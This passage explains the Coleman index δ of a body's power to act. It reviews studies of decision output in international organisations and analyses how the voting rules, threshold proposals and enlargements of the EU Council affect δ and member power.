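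Differences in preferences reduced output, and did so more under unanimity than under majority voting, as the models with correlated votes predict. The effect of preferences can be hard to separate from the effect of size. The Whaling Commission had 88 members by 2016, which under a three-quarters rule gives a δ of 0.00014%, about 1/160 of its value with 49 members. Its output did fall after a peak, but its members are also split between whaling nations and states that want to protect whales.

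In *Decision-making in international organizations*, a later study of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) used a better measure of the rules. They scored how far each organisation had replaced national vetoes with majority voting in each year. To compare bodies as different as the Whaling Commission and the European Union, they measured each year's growth in the number of decisions relative to the previous three years and to the organisation's whole earlier record.

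More majority voting was associated with better performance compared with an organisation's long-term record. Moving from a majority-voting score typical of the lower quarter of organisations to one typical of the upper quarter corresponded to a rise of 0.14 on the performance index, where 1 means no change. The index compares logarithms, so this does not mean 14% more decisions. When performance was compared with the previous three years, majority voting made no clear difference on its own. Reforms that extended it seemed to help quickly only where an organisation already used it widely.

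This is the best evidence that restrictive rules hold back decisions, but it is a limited test of δ. The score reflects the kind of majority that a body requires, while δ also depends on the number of members and their weights. In this study the number of members had no clear effect on performance, and the 2016 result has the wrong pattern across voting rules. Neither study therefore firmly supports the steep fall of δ with size, which accounts for the tiny values in Lane's table.

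Neither study can measure the quantity that δ describes, because δ is a share of proposals and an archive of decisions contains only the proposals that passed. A body that drops every contested text before the vote leaves the same record as one that never receives a contested text. Counting decisions also gives a minor budget decision the same weight as a major treaty.

The Security Council's output grew in the 1990s even though its voting rule, and so its formal δ of 2.6%, had not changed since 1965. Sommerer and colleagues attribute this growth to a change in politics, as the great powers vetoed fewer proposals after the Cold War ended. The index could not have forecast the growth because it is based on counting coalitions.

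This would probably not have troubled Coleman, who offered his analysis of formal rules only as "a useful input" to predictions of behaviour. Predictions about the Security Council also depend on how often the five permanent members agree and how often they abstain instead of using a veto. Depending on these, the chance that a proposal passes can be anywhere from near zero to nearly one, even though the rule's δ stays the same.

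## What does the index show about the Council of the European Union?

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member governments pass laws, usually together with the European Parliament. Unlike the Security Council, which has used the same voting rule since 1965, it has changed its rule many times, so we can follow δ through several reforms and ask whether its behaviour changed too.

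### From 15 members to 25

Until 2014 each government had a fixed number of votes, and a qualified majority meant just over 70% of them. From 1995 the quota was 62 of 87 votes, and a proposal that did not come from the European Commission also needed the support of at least ten of the 15 members. Ten more countries joined in May 2004. In their study of European voting systems, Carreras and colleagues compare δ under the 1995 rule, a temporary rule that lasted until October 2004, and the rule that followed.

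| From | Members | Requirement for a Commission proposal | δ | δ for other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 15 | 62 of 87 votes | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| May 2004 | 25 | 88 of 124 votes | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| November 2004 | 25 | 232 of 321 votes, 13 states, 62% of the population | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Today | 27 | 15 states, 65% of the population | 13.2% | about 0.8% |

The enlargement of 2004 cut δ by more than half. The Treaty of Nice rule, which applied from November 2004, required a minimum share of the votes, a minimum number of states and, if a government asked for a check, a minimum share of the population. Proposals from outside the Commission needed 17 states instead of 13.

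Carreras and colleagues calculate δ for each part alone and for the parts combined.

| Requirements with 25 members | δ |
|---|---|
| 13 states | 50% |
| 62% of the population | 23.97% |
| 62% of the population and 13 states | 19.88% |
| 232 votes | 3.59% |
| 232 votes and 62% of the population | 3.59% |
| 232 votes, 62% of the population and 13 states | 3.59% |
| 17 states | 5.39% |
| 62% of the population and 17 states | 4.04% |
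| 232 votes, 62% of the population and 17 states | 2.22% |

The vote threshold was almost the only rule that limited which coalitions could pass a proposal. About 1.2 million coalitions had the required 232 votes. With the population figures that Carreras and colleagues use, only about fifty of these represented less than 62% of the population, and fewer than a thousand had under 13 states. Germany opposed all but one of the fifty or so coalitions that failed the population test. It had the same 29 votes as France, Italy and the United Kingdom but far more people, so the test gave it a slight advantage while barely reducing the Council's power to act.

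The vote requirement was so restrictive because its threshold was higher, at 72.3% of the votes compared with 62% of the population, and because votes were spread more evenly among governments than population was, so chance alone produced large majorities of votes less often. If each of the 25 governments votes by coin toss, the yes side's share of the votes has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and its share of the population about 16. The vote threshold was therefore 1.8 standard deviations above half, and the population threshold only 0.7.

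Carreras and colleagues concluded that the enlarged Union did not seem designed to take decisions effectively. They recommended dropping the votes and keeping the population test, with approval required from either 13 or 17 of the 25 states. Requiring 13 states would have raised δ from 3.6% to 19.9%. Requiring 17 would have raised it only to 4.0%, because that threshold is almost as restrictive as the votes were.

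When Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007, the threshold became 255 of 345 votes, and δ fell to about 2%. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025), Felsenthal and Machover had already warned in 2001 that the Nice thresholds were high enough to essentially paralyse decision-making.

### The double majority

The Treaty of Lisbon abolished the weighted votes. Since 1 November 2014, a proposal from the Commission has needed the support of at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Until 31 March 2017, any government could ask for a vote under the Nice rule, as Kleinowski (2019) notes. In *Elephant in the Room*, Kleinowski (2024) counts 17,732,348 winning coalitions among the 134,217,728 that 27 members can form, which gives a δ of 13.2%.

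The population test is now stricter than the requirement of 15 states. About 18% of coalitions would pass the population test alone, and 35% would pass the 15-state test alone. If the two tests were unrelated, only about 6% of coalitions would pass both. The actual figure is twice as high because coalitions with more states usually have more people.

The higher δ came with less power for individual governments to prevent action. Lane compares the Nice rule with the draft constitution of 2004, an early version of the double majority, for the 25 member states at the time. The change raises δ from 3.6% to 10.9%. It lowers Germany's power to prevent action from 0.78 to 0.725 and Luxembourg's from 0.185 to 0.121.

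Proposals that come from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, the High Representative, need 20 of the 27 states and 65% of the population. They are now much harder to pass than under the Nice rule, with a δ of about 0.8% compared with 2.2%. Kleinowski describes such votes as extremely rare, so the drop matters little in practice.

A group of fewer than four states cannot block a proposal, even if it has more than 35% of the population. This provision affects very few coalitions. With recent population figures, only 21 coalitions, each of 24 states, win because of it.

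### Moving the two thresholds

Petróczy and Csató calculated what would happen if the EU changed either threshold. They used the population figures that the Council adopted in December 2022, rounded to the nearest ten thousand. They tested 300 rules, combining every population threshold from 51% to 80% with every requirement from 11 to 20 states. They stopped at 80% because Germany, with 18.6% of the population, would have a veto at 82%.

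This calculation leaves out the four-state provision, as most do, because the provision affects only 21 of 134 million coalitions, too few to visibly change δ. In one of the 21, Germany, France and Italy, with 47% of the population, oppose all the other states. δ gives this case the same weight as any other, although governments would certainly treat it as more important.

In September 2023, a Franco-German group of experts proposed setting both thresholds at 60%. Since 60% of 27 states is 16.2, passing a measure would require 17 states. Petróczy and Csató found that this would cut δ from 13.2% to 8.4%. A lower population threshold cannot make up for the two additional states, because requiring 17 states limits δ to 12.4% even without a population test. A rule can match today's δ only if it requires at most 16 states and at most 68% of the population.

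They also looked for the rules that would disturb the balance of power least, meaning those under which the worst-affected country would lose the least of its Shapley–Shubik index. The table lists the five rules with the smallest losses, together with today's rule and the 60–60 proposal.

| States | Population | δ | Chance of passage with one shared probability | Largest relative loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
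| 15 (today) | 65% | 13.2% | 35% | – |
| 17 | 60% | 8.4% | 35% | more than 3.2% |
| 17 | 72% | 4.2% | 29% | 3.19% (Austria) |
| 16 | 67% | 8.8% | 33% | 3.21% (Romania) |
| 15 | 64% | 14.2% | 36% | 2.54% (Poland) |
| 14 | 61% | 20.8% | 39% | 1.98% (Spain) |
| 13 | 57% | 30.1% | 42% | 3.20% (Germany) |

If the EU required 14 states and 61% of the population, δ would rise by more than half, while no country's power would change by more than 3.5%. With 13 states and 57%, δ would more than double, and no country's power would change by more than 5.5%. Lowering both thresholds together has little effect on the balance of power because a lower state threshold benefits large states and a lower population threshold benefits small ones.

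The fourth column, which is not from Petróczy and Csató, applies the homogeneity model to the same populations and is accurate to about one percentage point. Petróczy and Csató consider this model the better description of the Council, since support from some countries makes others more likely to agree, but they calculate δ assuming that countries vote independently.

This inconsistency matters for the 60–60 proposal. If governments vote by coin toss, the number of yes votes is usually between 11 and 16, so raising the requirement from 15 states to 17 removes many coalitions. If they instead share one probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of yes votes from 0 to 27 is equally likely, and the higher requirement affects only two of these 28 numbers, 15 and 16. The lower population threshold lets enough larger coalitions win to roughly offset that loss. So 60–60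 cuts the number of winning coalitions by more than a third, but the chance of passing a proposal stays about the same under the model that Petróczy and Csató consider more realistic for the Council.

### Who would gain and lose

In general, Germany benefits from a higher population threshold and a lower number of states, and Malta from the reverse. The Netherlands and Romania, each with about 4% of the population, are hardly affected by either change. Poland's power responds oddly to some changes, staying the same with 14 states and 61% of the population but rising more than any other country's with 13 states and 57%. Petróczy and Csató suspect this is because no other country is close to Poland in size, which makes it hard to replace in a coalition. The 60–60 rule would strongly favour small countries because it lowers the population threshold and raises the number of states.

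Across the 300 rules, the number of countries that gain power ranges from 4 to 23. No rule with a δ above 13.2% benefits both a majority of countries and a majority of the population. Still, some rules are easier to get countries to accept than similar ones. For example, if 14 states are required, a population threshold of 63% would benefit seven countries with 75% of the population, while a threshold of 62% would benefit twelve countries with 78.5%.

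These findings depend on the Shapley–Shubik index, whose values always add up to 1, so one country can gain only if another loses. This can be misleading. Two of the strictest rules, one requiring 19 states with 79% of the population and the other 20 states with 80%, would increase the power of 23 countries with 51.8% of the population. But a Council that needs 20 states can have a δ of at most 1%, so the 23 countries would get a larger share of the influence in a body that could hardly act.

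At 14 states and 61%, by contrast, Spain would lose 2% of its share, but δ would rise by 58%. Spain and every other member would probably gain on an index whose total rises with δ, such as the Coleman–Shapley index. Whether governments would see this as a gain depends on whether they want the Council to act more often.

### From unanimity to a qualified majority

The Council still needs unanimity on foreign and security policy, indirect taxation, EU finances, citizenship and the admission of new members. With 27 members, only one coalition in 134 million can pass a proposal under unanimity. Moving a policy field to the current qualified majority would multiply δ by 17.7 million. If all members share one probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a qualified majority succeeds about ten times as often as unanimity (35% versus 3.6%).

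The first figure is absurd as a forecast, but in both models, moving a policy field out of unanimity changes the Council's ability to act far more than moving the qualified-majority thresholds by a few points.

Both models also overstate the difficulty of unanimity, because an abstention does not block a unanimous decision, although it counts as a no under a qualified majority. If each government independently votes yes half the time, abstains a quarter of the time and votes no a quarter of the time, a proposal that needs unanimity passes about once in 2,400 attempts. That is more than 50,000 times as often as it would pass if abstentions counted as no votes.

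The Franco-German group proposed combining the two reforms by moving all remaining policy decisions to a qualified majority and using the 60–60 thresholds to make this more acceptable to small countries. According to *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* (Ehin, 2025), a qualified majority already applies to 80–90% of the Council's legislative work. If the figure is 85% and the rest requires unanimity, the package would reduce the average chance of passage from 11.2% to 8.4% when governments toss coins, because the stricter thresholds would affect the 85% that already work by qualified majority. With one shared probability, it would increase the average chance from about 30% to 35%. Whether the package would make the EU more able to act thus depends on how independently its governments decide.

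The debate about extending qualified majority voting gained force after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when individual governments delayed or weakened sanctions. In 2024 the Conclave, an assembly of 50 European leaders, called for qualified majority voting to become general between 2030 and 2040. Germany has also pushed for wider use. The EU's heads of state and government could extend it to most of foreign policy without changing the treaties, but only by a unanimous decision. In March 2025 Ehin saw no sign of a consensus.

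Many small and newer member states fear that others will outvote them on matters of vital interest. *The Impact of Brexit on EU Council Voting*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), gives another reason for concern: the double majority already favours the largest states, and the British departure strengthened them further. *Brexit and Power in the Council of the European Union* (Kóczy, 2021) confirms that power shifted from the smallest members to the largest.

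In the coin-toss model, a government would be outvoted on at most 6.6% of proposals, half of δ, but the opponents worry specifically about losing votes on national security.

France and Germany, the two countries most associated with the reform, have not used their added weight to much effect. Arregui Moreno (2026) finds in *The repercussions of Brexit on EU decision making* that the two countries have struggled to present a unified strategic vision for the Union, and describes a Council of fragmented alliances and contested leadership. Changing the treaties would allow other reforms, such as new kinds of supermajority, but it would require long negotiations and perhaps national referendums, like those in which French and Dutch voters rejected the EU constitution in 2005. Ehin thinks that small countries will agree to give up unanimity only if the large ones offer them something substantial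 in return, and that the EU may well admit new members without reforming its voting first.

### What new members would do to δ

Unlike the old system, the double majority works for any number of members without a new negotiation. But rounding 55% up to a whole number of states affects δ as much as adding members does.

If Montenegro joined the EU, its roughly 620,000 people would hardly change the population test. But 55% of 28 states is 15.4, so the Council would need 16 states instead of 15, and δ would fall from 13.2% to about 12%. If another small country then joined, 16 of 29 states would be enough, and δ would return to about 13%.

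Ehin considers three larger enlargements: Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia; six Western Balkan countries; and all nine together. The table gives approximate values of δ for each.

| Members | States needed | Share of coalitions with enough states | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (today) | 15 | 35.1% | 13.2% |
| 30, with Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia | 17 | 29.2% | about 11% |
| 33, with the Western Balkans | 19 | 24.3% | about 10% |
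| 36, with all nine | 20 | 30.9% | about 11% |

Admitting only the Western Balkan countries would lower δ more than admitting all nine countries, because a proposal would need the support of 19 of 33 states (57.6%) rather than 20 of 36 (55.6%). In every case the reduction is much smaller than in 2004. If all states share one probability of voting yes, the chance of passage stays close to 35% for all of these Councils.

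An earlier study by Mylona in 2007, which Kovács and colleagues summarise, similarly found that admitting the Western Balkans would greatly reduce the Council's efficiency under the Nice rule but not under the double majority. Conversely, when the United Kingdom left in 2020, the number of states required fell from 16 of 28 to 15 of 27, and Ehin cites research that found a significant improvement in the Council's power to act.

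Adding members would change the distribution of power in the Council more than its ability to act. Kovács and colleagues find that admitting the six Western Balkan countries would increase the power of the smallest current members and reduce that of the largest. If all nine prospective members joined, every current member would lose power, and Ukraine would have the fifth-largest share.

### Consensus in the Council

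δ does not measure how often the Council agrees. If it did, the Council would reject most of what reaches it, but most decisions pass without a formal vote. According to Ehin, officials from all member states first examine a Commission proposal in one of about 150 working parties. Their governments' ambassadors in Brussels then discuss it, and finally the ministers do. Around two thirds of the items on the ministers' agenda arrive already agreed, and the ministers generally adopt them without debate.

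During these negotiations, a government that expects to lose usually joins the majority, sometimes after adding a statement of its reservations. Lane calls this implicit voting, since any government unhappy with the bargaining can demand a real vote. Large countries can also use their influence at the last moment, as Germany did in 2023 when it held up an agreed law to phase out combustion engines.

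The 2004 enlargement is a test of how useful δ is for understanding this process. δ fell from 7.8% to 3.6%, but the studies that Ehin reviews did not find the gridlock many people had expected. The share of laws adopted by consensus did not fall, and governments disagreed mostly in the same policy areas as before. However, meetings at all levels became considerably longer and more formal, governments negotiated more beforehand, and the Commission and the government chairing the Council had to do more to broker agreements.

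The evidence therefore contradicts the idea that δ predicts the share of proposals that pass. It is consistent with a lower δ making each agreement more work, but does not prove it, because the number of members changed at the same time as the thresholds, and twenty-five delegations need more time to speak than fifteen under any voting rule. Treaty reforms and new working methods also helped the Council reach decisions. Ehin cites the view that enlargement improved the EU's capacity to decide because it prompted such changes.

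The switch to the double majority in 2014 would be a cleaner test, because the rule changed while the number of members stayed at 28. δ rose to several times its previous level, so if it measured the pressure to compromise, governments should now outvote one another more often. Ehin reports more open disagreement in recent years, but researchers link it to the growing political controversy around EU policies. The old rule could also still be used until 2017, which makes it harder to date the change.

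### A Council that votes on the Commission's proposals

The formula for δ also includes many situations that rarely occur, such as a Commission proposal that all 27 governments oppose. Kleinowski tried to exclude them by assuming that at least 55% of the states support any Commission proposal and that no more than two of the five largest oppose it.

He checked both assumptions against the record. In a database of Council votes from July 2009 to February 2022, he found no law that the Council had adopted by qualified majority against three large states. He also examined 105 proposals on which work had stopped or which the Commission had withdrawn. A majority of governments was unwilling to support the proposal in only seven of these cases. Three of the seven concerned the proposal's legal basis, and four the status of Gibraltar.

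The assumptions leave about 32.8 million of the 134 million coalitions. Of these, 17,731,462 win. If the remaining coalitions are equally likely, a proposal passes 54% of the time, which is about four times δ.

Most of the increase comes from the assumptions. The first guarantees that every proposal meets the requirement of 15 states, so only the population test is left. Together, the assumptions remove 101 million coalitions, of which only 886 are winning. The record of adopted laws is also weak evidence for the second assumption, because three large states with a single ally can usually block a proposal, and the database does not include the proposals they blocked. The model is still a useful correction because it shows how strongly δ depends on counting proposals that the Commission would never make.

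It also changes Coleman's two indices for individual members in different ways. The power to prevent action changes by at most 2.1%, because the number of winning coalitions is almost the same in both models. But the model removes most of the coalitions that fail, so the seven most populous states have much more power to initiate action than in the coin-toss model.

Neither model covers the whole procedure. König and Bräuninger count the Commission and, where its consent is necessary, the Parliament as part of every winning coalition, because the Council usually cannot pass a law without them. If each agrees half the time, independently of the other and of the Council, the chance that a law passes is a quarter of 13.2%, or 3.3%. In reality the Commission has already agreed to its own proposal, and negotiators from the Parliament and the Council usually settle the text before either votes.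 More than 85% of laws under the ordinary legislative procedure now pass at the first reading.

According to Kleinowski, the governments that negotiated the Lisbon rule cared more about which small groups could block a proposal than about how many coalitions could win. In his model, 331 groups of four states can form a blocking minority, and Germany belongs to 324 of them. A government might therefore resist a reform that raised δ but left it with fewer blocking partners, even if its Shapley–Shubik index stayed the same.
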